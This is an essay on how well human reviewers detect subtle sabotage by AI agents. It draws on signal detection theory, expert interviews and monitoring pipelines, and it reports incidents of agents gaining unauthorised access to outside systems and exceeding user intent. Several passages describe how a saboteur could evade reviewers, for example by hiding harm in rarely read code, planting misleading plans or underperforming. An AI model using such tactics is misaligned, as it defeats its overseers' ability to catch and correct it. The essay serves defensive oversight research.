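# What makes a human overseer good at noticing subtle sabotage by AI agents

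## What an overseer of AI agents sees, and how detection is scored

Human oversight of AI agents means having people check what an AI system has done or is about to do, with the power to stop it or report it. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. It reads files, searches the web, and writes and runs code, choosing each step based on the last result, sometimes for hours without human input. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening, and note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

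Overseers (or reviewers) have to notice, among other things, subtle sabotage, which is deliberate harm that an agent does in a way that looks like ordinary work or an honest mistake. Some people are probably much better at this than others, and their knowledge, experience, attitude and working conditions may explain why. Much of the evidence on this comes from nursing, radiology, security screening and code review. It applies only in part to AI agents because an agent, unlike a radiology scan, writes its own explanation.

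### What reaches the reviewer

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) includes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (out-of-date copies of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

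How much of this a person sees depends on the setup. If permission prompts are on, the user sees the delete command before it runs and allows or refuses it. When an agent edits code, a colleague may receive a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to review before they are added to the shared code. The agent usually finishes with a report summarising its own work. An automated monitor, often another language model, may also check sessions as they run and pass suspicious ones to a human.

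All of these are based on the trace, the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and tool use. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Many participants found it wordy and repetitive. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

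The commands and screenshots in a trace show what happened, while the reasons and summaries are text the model generated about it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of account "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence".

### Three jobs

Most users of agents know oversight as approving actions one by one. Anthropic's first count found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so these figures alone do not show that users were careless. Since August 2026, an automated classifier has made most of these decisions by default for many subscribers, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A person reviewing a pull request also approves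 changes before they take effect, but sees a whole set of them at once and has more time.

A person who reviews flagged cases can catch only what the automated monitoring passes on. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 describes how the company monitored its staff's use of Claude Code. A supervising model flagged on the order of 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm and, in a separate step, summarised the rest. One specialist then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, roughly one for every 500 flags. The volume has very likely grown since, because Anthropic has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In an early pilot, the supervising model flagged 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks. A reviewer who saw only flagged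 cases would have missed the other 9%, however skilled.

Auditing happens after any harm is done. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of them. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and this search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The runs in which the incidents occurred each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Auditors can also use a transcript to run experiments, which nobody can do at a permission prompt. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from chosen points with altered evidence to see whether its actions changed.

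Other papers classify oversight differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the older labels of a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, "on the loop", who handles exceptions, and "over the loop", who reviews aggregate performance. Auditing fits "over the loop" only loosely, since an auditor may spend days on a single transcript. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also counts testing models before release as oversight. For human skill, the important difference is what the overseer has to work with. An approver has a line of text and a few seconds, while an auditor may have the full record and a laboratory, so someone who excels at one job need not excel at the other.

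### Sabotage and honest error

Anthropic's definition of "sabotage" is broader than the one above. It includes tampering that raises the risk of catastrophe even when a model does it inadvertently. That suits a company estimating total risk, but intent matters to a reviewer because what to do after the discovery depends on it.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, it may misjudge how much the action will affect, it may be following instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Only the last is sabotage by the agent itself. An approver can ignore the difference, since the right response in every case is to block the action. An auditor has to distinguish sabotage from a mistake, because a mistake needs repair, but sabotage also casts doubt on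 everything else the same model has worked on.

Sabotage and honest mistakes can look identical. If an agent testing a safety filter leaves out the hardest cases, the edit and the flattering result are the same whether the agent was careless or meant to sabotage the test. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a pattern across sessions. The agent's stated reasons are a poor guide. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their conduct was reckless, and it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims from what Claude said it believed. It found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task, so these cases were not sabotage,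 but "honest mistake" does not describe them well either.

Evidence about how people catch errors applies only partly to sabotage, because a saboteur can choose which signs to leave. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. A cue is a feature of a situation that an experienced person links to a particular event or danger. Skill helps with noticing and interpreting cues. Ordinary errors often leave cues where experience has taught reviewers to look, but a capable saboteur can put the harm where reviewers rarely look and write a plausible reason next to it.

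A plausible explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer even when nobody intends to deceive them. In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers often justified doing so by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. Automated monitors can be misled in a similar way. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most serious of the incidents because that reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated.

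High scores on visible errors are therefore weak evidence that an overseer will catch hidden ones. Chen and colleagues gave AI overseers recommendations with planted errors and always kept the contradicting evidence on the screen. The overseers rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations, but Chen and colleagues note that this result does not cover concealed errors. Anthropic likewise expects its own follow-up investigations to catch blatant misconduct, but perhaps not subtler forms without a "smoking gun".

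Some of the older evidence should still carry over well. Fatigue affects reviewers whatever the agent intends, and the arithmetic of rare events is the same for sabotage as for tumours. Most sabotage also has to change something, such as deleting a file or altering a number, and the agent can't undo that change by misreporting it. However, an agent that does harm by holding back effort may leave nothing to find.

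### Hits, false alarms and the line between them

Researchers score detection with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

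The theory supposes that every case arouses some amount of suspicion. Harmless cases spread in a bell curve around a low average and harmful ones around a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer decides to flag. In the simplest version, with two curves of equal width, both follow from the observed rates:

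d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the reviewer flags readily.

If 10 of 10,000 agent sessions contain sabotage, the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) is 0.1%. This figure is illustrative, not a measured rate. A reviewer with 80% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, which is good discrimination. This reviewer catches 8 of the 10 sabotaged sessions but also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, about 500. Only 8 of the roughly 508 flags, under 2%, are correct. If each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes about 127 hours.

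The same person could draw the line elsewhere. All three rows below have the same d′.

| Readiness to flag | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sabotage caught (of 10) | Harmless sessions flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (c = 1.24) | 50% | 0.6% | 5 | 64 | 7% |
| As in the example (c = 0.40) | 80% | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Quick (c = −0.04) | 90% | 11.4% | 9 | 1,140 | 0.8% |

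If this reviewer adopted a criterion strict enough to make most flags correct, they would lose most of their hits. To keep an 80% hit rate and have half of all flags correct, the reviewer would need a d′ of about 4. Overall accuracy does not reflect this tradeoff, since a reviewer who never flags anything judges 99.9% of sessions correctly, compared with 95% for the reviewer in the example.

A second review helps, which is one reason to make judging flagged cases a separate job. Sabotaged sessions make up 1.6% of flagged sessions, compared with 0.1% of all sessions. A second reviewer of equal skill would confirm about 6 of the 8 sabotaged sessions and only 25 of the 500 harmless ones, so about one in five confirmed flags would be right. This assumes that the reviewers judge independently, but in practice a harmless session that looks bad to one reviewer will often look bad to the next.

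The two-stage classifier in Claude Code uses the same arrangement, with models in place of people. According to Anthropic, the fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a slower second stage re-examined the blocked actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. By the formulas above, c rose from about −0.1 to 0.8 and d′ from 2.9 to 3.6, so the system blocked less readily and was also better at distinguishing dangerous actions from ordinary ones. The d′ values are rough because the miss rates are based on only 52 real dangerous actions.

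Many published results give only one of the two rates the formulas need. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, which is a hit rate. Without the rate at which the same testers refused harmless commands, we can't tell whether they failed to see the danger or were reluctant to refuse any command. Better knowledge might fix the first problem, and different instructions might fix the second.

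It is also hard to measure how well a reviewer catches real sabotage, because there is so little of it. With only ten harmful cases, catching one more raises the hit rate by ten percentage points. Researchers and employers therefore use seeded tests, in which they place known bad cases among real work. This makes bad cases more common than they normally are, and their rarity may affect how readily people flag a case.

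### What might make a reviewer good

Six things could plausibly make an overseer better at noticing subtle sabotage. Knowledge of the subject matter would let a reviewer see that a statistical test is wrong for the data or that a deleted check was there for a reason. Familiarity with the particular system means knowing how this agent usually works and how this company's code usually looks, so that a departure stands out. Security experience brings the habit of asking what an action would allow someone to do later. Past exposure to sabotage, in real cases or in exercises, might teach cues that general training does not. People may also have stable differences in their natural aptitude for picking out faint signals. The last candidate is the reviewer's stance, which can range from expecting nothing wrong to actively searching for trouble.

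Knowledge, familiarity and stance may not all affect the same measure. Knowledge and familiarity should raise d′, because they make harmful and harmless cases look more different. Stance could mainly shift the criterion, in which case a suspicious reviewer would catch more sabotage but also raise more false alarms. Expertise does not fix the criterion in place. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI assistant shifted how much evidence people required before deciding, even among experts in the field.

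Working conditions limit all six. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, names four components of effective oversight of agents: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention. A reviewer can bring the knowledge, but the other three depend heavily on what the system's builders and the employer provide.

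## Interviews with experts who noticed trouble early

Nurses, fire commanders and weather forecasters often have to notice danger before it is obvious. Since the 1980s psychologists have interviewed them about how they do it, and the answers bear on three of the qualities that might make a good reviewer: knowledge, familiarity with the system, and stance. The field behind these interviews, naturalistic decision making, studies how experienced people make decisions in their jobs, where time is short, information is incomplete and mistakes matter. Its founders doubted that laboratory research could explain how such people decide. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, objected that experimenters usually gave artificial tasks to people with no experience of them, allowed plenty of time and attached no personal consequences to a bad decision.

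### How the interviews work

The field's main tool is the critical decision method. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, a page on the psychologist's own website, he and two colleagues developed it in a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. The interviewer asks about a real event that was out of the ordinary. Klein and MacGregor avoided routine events because experts handle them so automatically that they can't describe what they know. They also avoided events that were new to everyone, because experts have no expertise to draw on in them. In events between these extremes, "expertise is stretched far enough to become visible".

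Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the interview into four "sweeps" through the same story:

1. The expert picks an incident in which they made the decisions themselves and tells it from start to finish, with little interruption.
2. The interviewer tells the story back, the expert corrects it, and together they draw up a timeline. In one study of emergency commanders, the interviewer asked participants to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name its key scenes.
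3. They go through it again, stopping at the turning points. The interviewer asks what the expert noticed there, what they expected to happen next, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered doing.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as how a novice would have acted or what the expert would now do differently.

An interviewer would want to ask someone who had caught an AI agent misbehaving at which line of the trace they slowed down and what they had expected to see there instead.

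Interviews can show what experts attend to, but they can't measure how good the experts are. People forget events and rearrange them, so researchers in this field treat the accounts as sources of hypotheses. Experts also choose which incident to tell, and Klein and MacGregor warned that mental shortcuts, such as relying on whatever comes easily to mind, bias that choice. Researchers then make their own selection. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents in which a less experienced person might have failed, which will make experience seem to matter in almost every case. The interviews can't provide hit rates or false alarm rates, because they leave out sabotage that no one noticed and nobody counts the same experts' false alarms. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend such methods for building theories, but consider them unsuited to comparing groups or establishing general facts.

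The right people to interview are also hard to find. Klein and MacGregor note that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill, that senior people are often too busy, and that some of the best performers dislike talking about their work. Finding experts is even harder for AI agents, because known cases of deliberate sabotage are so rare that hardly anyone can have experience catching them.

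### Recognising a situation as typical

The recognition-primed decision model came from interviews with fire commanders. The commanders rarely reported comparing options. They recognised a fire as a type they knew, which gave them a sense of what they could achieve, what to watch, what would probably happen next and how people usually respond.

In the simplest form of the model, the person then acts at once. A commander realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls in a second alarm. When people have a little more time, they check the usual response by imagining it first. The head of a rescue team may play a rescue through in his mind once or twice before he gives the order. If the imagined response fails, they adjust it or move on to the next most typical one. One commander who was trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an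 overpass thought of using a harness and saw that it wouldn't work. He rejected a second standard piece of equipment too, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it and went ahead. He considered each option in turn, without comparing the three.

Recognising a familiar kind of session helps a reviewer mainly by telling them what to expect. Someone who recognises an ordinary bug fix will expect the agent to open certain files and run certain tests, and can notice if it doesn't. This habit can also help a saboteur, because reviewers usually approve sessions that look typical. People also need good feedback to learn to recognise situations reliably, and reviewers of agents seldom find out what they missed.

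Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they use it but cannot fully put it into words. Woods and Hollnagel's *Discovering Patterns in Joint Cognitive Systems at Work* describes a team that watched nuclear control room operators deal with simulated faults in the year after the Three Mile Island accident. In several simulations, one operator went over to the reactor displays, and the observers couldn't tell how he knew to look there. When they asked, they got only vague, general comments. A company that asks its best reviewers to write down what they look for may therefore get a list that omits the cues they actually use. Asking about a particular moment can recover some of these cues. A study of paramedics did this with the critical decision method and produced a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims, including some that appear before the standard symptoms.

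### Two nurses and one infant

Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2005), in *Problem Detection*, used such interviews to study when people first become concerned that events are going wrong, often before they know what the problem is. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier projects, which included interviews with 19 neonatal intensive care nurses, 37 weather forecasters and 26 fire commanders. They also interviewed five commanders of wildland fire crews, who had recently had to decide when to retreat to safe ground, and three surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions. The surgeons watched videos of such operations, in which the difficult judgment is when to give up on the small incisions and open the patient. Klein and colleagues sought out difficult cases and did not count how often anything occurred, so the paper gives an explanation with examples but no measurements.

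The paper's main example comes from a nurse who was training a newcomer. Near the end of a shift, she walked past an incubator and the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. A heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding, and his chart showed an unstable temperature. The trainee caring for him said he seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse went straight to the doctor, who put the baby on antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

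The trainee had the same information as her instructor. She had even noticed that the baby's temperature was dropping, as it had for four readings in a row, and had turned up the heat in the incubator. She took this to mean that the baby was cold, while her instructor saw it as part of a pattern that meant he was ill. Klein and colleagues think the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin, but she lacked an alternative explanation that connected the skin, the bleeding and the temperature.

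They explain the difference with the data/frame model. A frame is the explanation through which a person understands a situation, and Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* defines making sense of events as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A few facts suggest a frame, which then guides what the person looks for next and determines which further facts count as data. People can fill in their frame, question it, compare it with another, replace it, or protect it by explaining away whatever doesn't fit. On this account, detecting a problem begins with questioning the frame. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* describes the model as the sensemaking theory with the most traction among researchers on naturalistic decision making. This suggests that they find it useful for describing cases, but not that it can predict who will notice what.

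Unlike an infant, who can't explain its symptoms, an agent supplies an interpretation of its own actions in its trace. It states its plan at the top and gives reasons that tie each step to that plan. A reviewer who has accepted that the agent is speeding up a slow test will tend to see a deleted check as part of that work.

### Does suspicion build up?

Klein and colleagues were arguing against a theory that Cowan proposed in a management journal in 1986. In that theory, small discrepancies between how things are and how people want them to be accumulate until they pass a threshold. Only then do people notice them and decide whether they have a problem.

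Klein and colleagues objected that people compare events with what they expect more than with what they want. A patient's slow recovery from surgery, for example, may be unwelcome without being a sign that anything is wrong. They also argued that a discrepancy must mean something to a person before it can add to any total, and the trainee's four temperature readings did not add up to anything for her. This seems circular, because people would have to suspect a problem before they could recognize the cues that make them suspect it. They answer that in subtle cases people recognize the cues and suspect the problem at the same time. The experienced nurse saw the mottled skin as a sign that the baby might be in trouble as soon as she noticed it.

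Klein and colleagues' last objection is that doubt may not grow steadily as people pass over small signs. Someone who has seen several and done nothing has probably explained each of them away, and may be more committed to the original story as a result. That person would hold on to the story and at some point abandon it all at once. Klein and colleagues predicted that decisive evidence would have less effect on someone who had already explained away a series of minor anomalies, but they had not tested this.

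The interviews can't settle the dispute. A weakness of Cowan's model is that it wasn't based on data from actual incidents, but Klein and colleagues deliberately looked for subtle incidents, where expertise was most likely to matter. People may also remember a moment of insight even if their doubts had been growing gradually. Klein and colleagues' account is also not quite consistent. They accept that people in some incidents reacted to several anomalies together, which they say fits Cowan's model, but then conclude that none of the cases fit a framework of accumulating discrepancies.

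In signal detection theory's terms, Cowan was mainly describing a criterion, the amount of suspicion a person needs before acting. Klein and colleagues asked why the same case arouses suspicion in one person and not in another, which is closer to sensitivity. The two accounts suggest different remedies for overseers. If suspicion accumulates, reviewers should log small oddities across an agent's sessions and look harder once there are enough of them. If noticing requires a new frame, the log will stay nearly empty, because reviewers will find an innocent reason for each oddity and not write it down. Giving them a rival explanation to try out would then help more, for instance by asking what they would expect to find in this session if the agent had wanted the test to fail. A company could do both, and could use software to count simple things such as skipped tests, whether or not anyone finds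 them suspicious.

### Trends, silences and conflicting readings

The infant's falling temperature was a trend, so several readings together meant more than any one alone. In other cases in the paper, the clue was something that failed to happen. In the 1991 war to free Kuwait, a US naval commander aboard a cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had launched an Exocet missile roughly towards him. He got his crew ready to defend the ship, then noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile, although all of them should have been detecting it. He decided that the report was probably wrong, which it was, and turned his main attention to other matters while keeping the ship ready to defend itself.

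The commander could notice that silence only because he knew what he should have been hearing. His reasoning also depended on the other ships having their own sensors. An agent's trace often has no such independent sources. If an agent reports making a backup and three later log entries mention it, all four statements come from the same agent. A record kept by the storage system would be closer to a message from another ship, because the agent didn't write it.

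In another case the cue was a conflict between two sources. A nurse received a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking. A quick blood test put the baby's blood sugar somewhere between 45 and 90, and staff called for a laboratory test only if the figure was below 45. The nurse didn't believe the reading. She knew that big babies are prone to low blood sugar and that the quick test could be spoiled in several ways, such as by washing the blood off with water of the wrong temperature. She repeated the test several times but still didn't trust it. Finally she asked someone from the laboratory, who was on the unit for another reason, to run a proper test, which gave a result of 25.

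This nurse explained away objective data to keep her frame, as people also do when they miss a problem. Her story counts as an example of expertise because she turned out to be right, and if the laboratory had found normal blood sugar, she would probably never have told it to an interviewer. Still, she got a better measurement from an independent source, which people who are merely stubborn often fail to do.

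The agent examples in the table are invented illustrations and do not come from real incidents.

| Kind of cue | Case from the interviews | Possible counterpart in an agent's trace (invented) | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | The infant's temperature falls over four readings | The agent runs slightly fewer tests in each of five sessions, while every summary reports that all tests passed | The team is retiring old tests |
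| Missing event | No other ship reports the missile | An agent that normally runs the access tests after editing login code finishes without running them | The edit was too small to need them |
| Inconsistency between sources | The quick test looks normal but the baby looks ill | The agent's summary describes a check of 5,000 records, but the command's output lists 500 | The output shows only the first page |

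The innocent explanation will usually be true, so a reviewer who treats every such cue as sabotage will raise many false alarms. But these three are easy to check. The reviewer can compare the list of tests with last month's, run the access tests, or count the records, all without relying on the agent's own account.

### Expertise, stance and attention

Klein and colleagues name three factors that most often determined whether people noticed a problem: expertise, stance and the management of attention.

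They use "expertise" to mean not only sharp perception but also a sense of what is typical, knowledge of which signs tend to occur together, and an understanding of how instruments can mislead. In a nuclear plant, some equipment is always out of order and has to wait for the next shutdown. Operators need to keep track of these known faults, or they will misread the displays. Code reviewers are in a similar position when half a dozen tests are known to fail at random. A newcomer may mistake such a failure for a warning, or may learn to ignore failures altogether.

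Familiarity with a particular case can also matter. A nurse who looked after the same very premature infant every night noticed fine tremors on one side of his body. She told the charge nurse she thought they were seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and the baby's oxygen level dropped with each one. He was also making small sucking movements with his tongue, which babies born that early do not normally do. By the third night she had convinced one physician, and tests found a severe bleed. The baby recovered and went home with no damage. The nurse was right on the first night but needed two more to persuade someone with the power to act, and an overseer who can only recommend stopping an agent could lose time in the same way.

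In their account, a person's stance can range from denying that anything could go wrong to overreacting to every passing signal. Skilled weather forecasters came to work looking for "the problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather picture that would need close watching, while less skilled ones often just tried to make the best estimate. In half of the neonatal incidents, the nurses were already in an alert state that helped them see what early cues meant. That figure is hard to interpret because there is no record of how often nurses were just as alert on nights when nothing was wrong, or when they missed something. Experiments, unlike interviews, can vary stance directly.

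Attention is limited, so people also have to choose what to monitor and which sources to use. Sources differ in how much they cover, how quickly they update, how far people can trust them and how much effort they take. The surgeons worked with long instruments through small holes, so they could not feel the tissue as well as in open surgery. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary loses information in a similar way. The full log may be available, but it takes time to read, and part of the skill is deciding when it is worth reading.

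Some of the experts guarded against their own optimism by setting limits in advance. One wildland firefighter described setting "an egg timer in my mind" when things weren't going as fast as expected, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. One surgeon would open the patient if the team had not identified a particular duct within another five minutes. A reviewer could similarly refuse any change they can't account for after ten minutes, however reasonable the agent's explanation seems by then.

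Klein and colleagues also suspected in 2005 that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation would be slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who have to form their own. They cited research in which people missed flaws in solutions a machine had proposed, and other research in which people handled difficult cases better when software criticised their reasoning instead of proposing a solution. An AI agent that does the whole job and then hands over a summary for approval is much more like the software that proposes solutions.

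### Why experts explain anomalies away

Expertise can also get in the way. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, call it fixation when people keep an assessment that made sense at first, even though later evidence gave them opportunities to revise it. They describe three observed patterns. Some people jump between many hypotheses and never consider the right one. Others stay with one idea and keep repeating the same action or checking the same readings. Others decide that everything is fine and discount each sign that it isn't, which seems to be the most dangerous pattern for oversight.

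Fixation is encouraged by what researchers call garden path problems, in which early cues point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer, and cues to the right answer come later and are usually weaker. Cook and Woods stress that people go wrong here because they apply a way of thinking that usually works to a problem it suits badly, not because they lack knowledge. Klein and colleagues add that fixation may be more common among experts, who are better equipped to explain away inconvenient data. For example, an experienced engineer can think of many good reasons for a line of code that a beginner may simply find odd.

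An agent could deliberately mislead its reviewer by putting a convincing plan at the start of its trace. Traces can also mislead reviewers when the agent doesn't intend it, as when Anthropic's first account of its 2026 incidents relied too heavily on what the models had written.

Only one of the five cases that Klein and colleagues detail involves deliberate deception. In a naval exercise, a cruiser was expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six appeared, the commander took them for the lead group and sent planes to intercept them far out. The six were a decoy, and the main raid of more than 30 came in from a different direction. The cruiser detected it too late to stop it at a safe distance. Klein and colleagues set this case aside as straightforward, since anyone could see the second raid on radar once it arrived. But it may be the most instructive of the five for sabotage, because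 the commander saw the first six aircraft and reacted correctly according to his frame, and his opponent had counted on that frame.

People can also treat a symptom so competently that they never find its cause. Cook and Woods describe a heart operation in which the team corrected a patient's low blood pressure without working out that a drug infusion, running by mistake, was lowering it. The team was right to correct the pressure first, because a surgical patient has to be stable before anyone can look for causes. A reviewer who undoes an agent's harmful change and moves on has also treated only the symptom, and an agent that made the change deliberately may try again elsewhere.

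Klein and colleagues report that in real and simulated emergencies at industrial plants, the people who correctly diagnosed the problem were often newcomers who had not shared the team's fixed view of events. This is a good argument for a second reviewer. However, the newcomers arrived after more data had come in, so they saw the strong early cues and the weak later ones together. Part of their advantage may have come from the order in which they received the evidence rather than from being new.

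A second reviewer should probably look at an agent's actions before reading the agent's explanation or the first reviewer's notes. Otherwise, the second reviewer adopts the interpretation they are supposed to question. Some organisations have tried related measures, such as having part of a team form its view separately or appointing one member to criticise the group's assessment.

Cook and Woods also caution against judging fixated people too harshly. Once someone points out the right answer, it seems obvious even to those who missed it, and it is easy to say that a particular cue should have alerted them. Unlike the original reviewer, an investigator who reads a trace after the sabotage is discovered knows which of its thousands of lines to look at.

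### How reverse engineers read hostile software

Reverse engineers work out what a program does, including what someone has tried to hide, without its original source code. They often do this because the program may be malware or contain a security flaw. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, interviewed 16 reverse engineers using a modified critical decision method. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. All had at least three years' experience. The researchers asked them to choose a program they had recently worked on and repeat the work while sharing their screen, because experts do many things automatically and might leave them out of a spoken account.

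The participants all worked in roughly the same way. They began with an overview, and 15 of the 16 listed the pieces of text inside the program and its calls to the operating system and other software. They used this to pick out parts worth a closer look, then scanned those for "beacons", the researchers' term for recognisable patterns that suggest what code is for. One malware analyst saw the addresses of three well-known websites, followed by code that tried to connect to each of them, and recognised from past cases that the program was checking whether it had an internet connection. Once the participants had a definite hypothesis, they tested it, 13 of them by running the program under chosen conditions. They read code line by line only when it was simple or when running it would have been too much trouble, and the researchers saw nobody read more than about 50 lines this way.

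Beacons are cues like those the nurses used, and experience played a similar role. Fifteen participants formed hypotheses by noticing similarities with earlier cases. Participants also knew the weaknesses of their tools, as the nurse knew those of her blood test. Many used a decompiler, which translates machine code into something easier to read and sometimes makes mistakes. One participant trusted his because it was "only wrong in specific ways", so he suspected the tool when it showed an endless loop that made no sense. Reviewers would likewise benefit from knowing how an agent's summaries tend to go wrong, although an agent may write its summaries to mislead them, whereas a decompiler's mistakes are unintentional.

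Reverse engineers have to build their own overview because nobody gives them one. A reviewer of an agent's work already has the agent's explanation and may be tempted to skip this step. The reviewer could start the same way as reverse engineers, by listing which files the agent changed, which commands it ran and which outside services it contacted, before reading what the agent wrote about the purpose of its work. No one in the study tried this on agents, and Votipka and colleagues state that their interviews can't show how effective any of the methods are, because they included no beginners for comparison and chose participants partly by self-rated skill.

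Malware analysts also generally have good reason to think the program in front of them is harmful, so their task is to find where the harm is and how it works. Most sessions that reach an agent's reviewer are harmless, so the reviewer first has to recognize which one to suspect.

The reverse engineers work quickly by choosing what not to read. One started with the largest functions when he had no better idea where to begin. Another skipped any function that the program used in a hundred different places, reasoning that it was probably something routine like an error check. Such shortcuts are unavoidable with programs of this size, and they mostly work on ordinary code. But an agent that had learned how people review code could also learn these shortcuts and hide sabotage where reviewers are unlikely to look.

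## Comparisons of experts and novices

Researchers measure how much better experts are than beginners by giving both groups the same cases and scoring their answers. Interviews can't measure this difference. In some occupations experienced people do much better, while in others people with many years in the job do no better than students. Whether experienced overseers of AI agents will do better than beginners depends on why the occupations differ.

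### Blood cells and mammograms

Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes of Experts*, asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to judge whether photographs of single white blood cells showed blast cells, an abnormal kind associated with acute leukaemia. The researchers used only images that three specialists had all classified the same way beforehand. Everyone, including the pathologists, had a short training session and then made 600 judgments. Half the images showed blasts.

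With up to five seconds per image, the students reached a d′ of 1.45. Pathologists who had completed fewer than four rotations in blood pathology reached 2.22, and those who had completed at least four reached 2.73. Someone who leans towards neither answer would be correct about 77%, 87% and 91% of the time at these values. The criterion did not change with experience. This fits the idea that knowledge raises sensitivity without changing readiness to flag. The difference between the two groups of pathologists is uncertain because each had only about nine people.

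In some blocks of trials, people had only one second to answer. In others, a red dot appeared before half of the images to signal that the next cell was probably a blast, and everyone knew the signal was right 65% of the time. Trueblood and colleagues analysed the answers with a diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. The threshold measures caution, and the starting point measures how far the person leans towards one answer before seeing the image. Students and pathologists both lowered their thresholds under time pressure and started closer to "blast" after the red dot.

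The hint shifted pathologists' judgments slightly, although the researchers had thought they might ignore one so weak. The simpler measures d′ and c did not reliably detect this shift in pathologists. The shift was reasonable, because a hint that is right 65% of the time is useful evidence. Trueblood and colleagues point out that an image usually reaches a senior pathologist only after a machine or a junior colleague has found something odd in it, so receiving the image is already a hint. A reviewer of agent sessions flagged by a monitor gets the same kind of hint with every case, and expertise probably won't keep it from influencing them. How much it should influence them depends on how often the monitor is right.

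Radiologists can sort normal mammograms from abnormal ones at better than chance after seeing each for half a second. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, untrained viewers stayed at chance even with unlimited time. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 radiologists on earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Doctors had reported these scans as normal, and some showed no visible sign of cancer even in hindsight, but the radiologists still sensed an abnormality more often than chance would explain.

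*Global processing provides malignancy evidence* describes two accounts of this ability. In one, a quick first look guides the radiologist's eyes to a particular lesion. In the other, the radiologist responds to the texture of the whole breast, which would explain why the signal appears even in a woman's healthy breast when the other has cancer.

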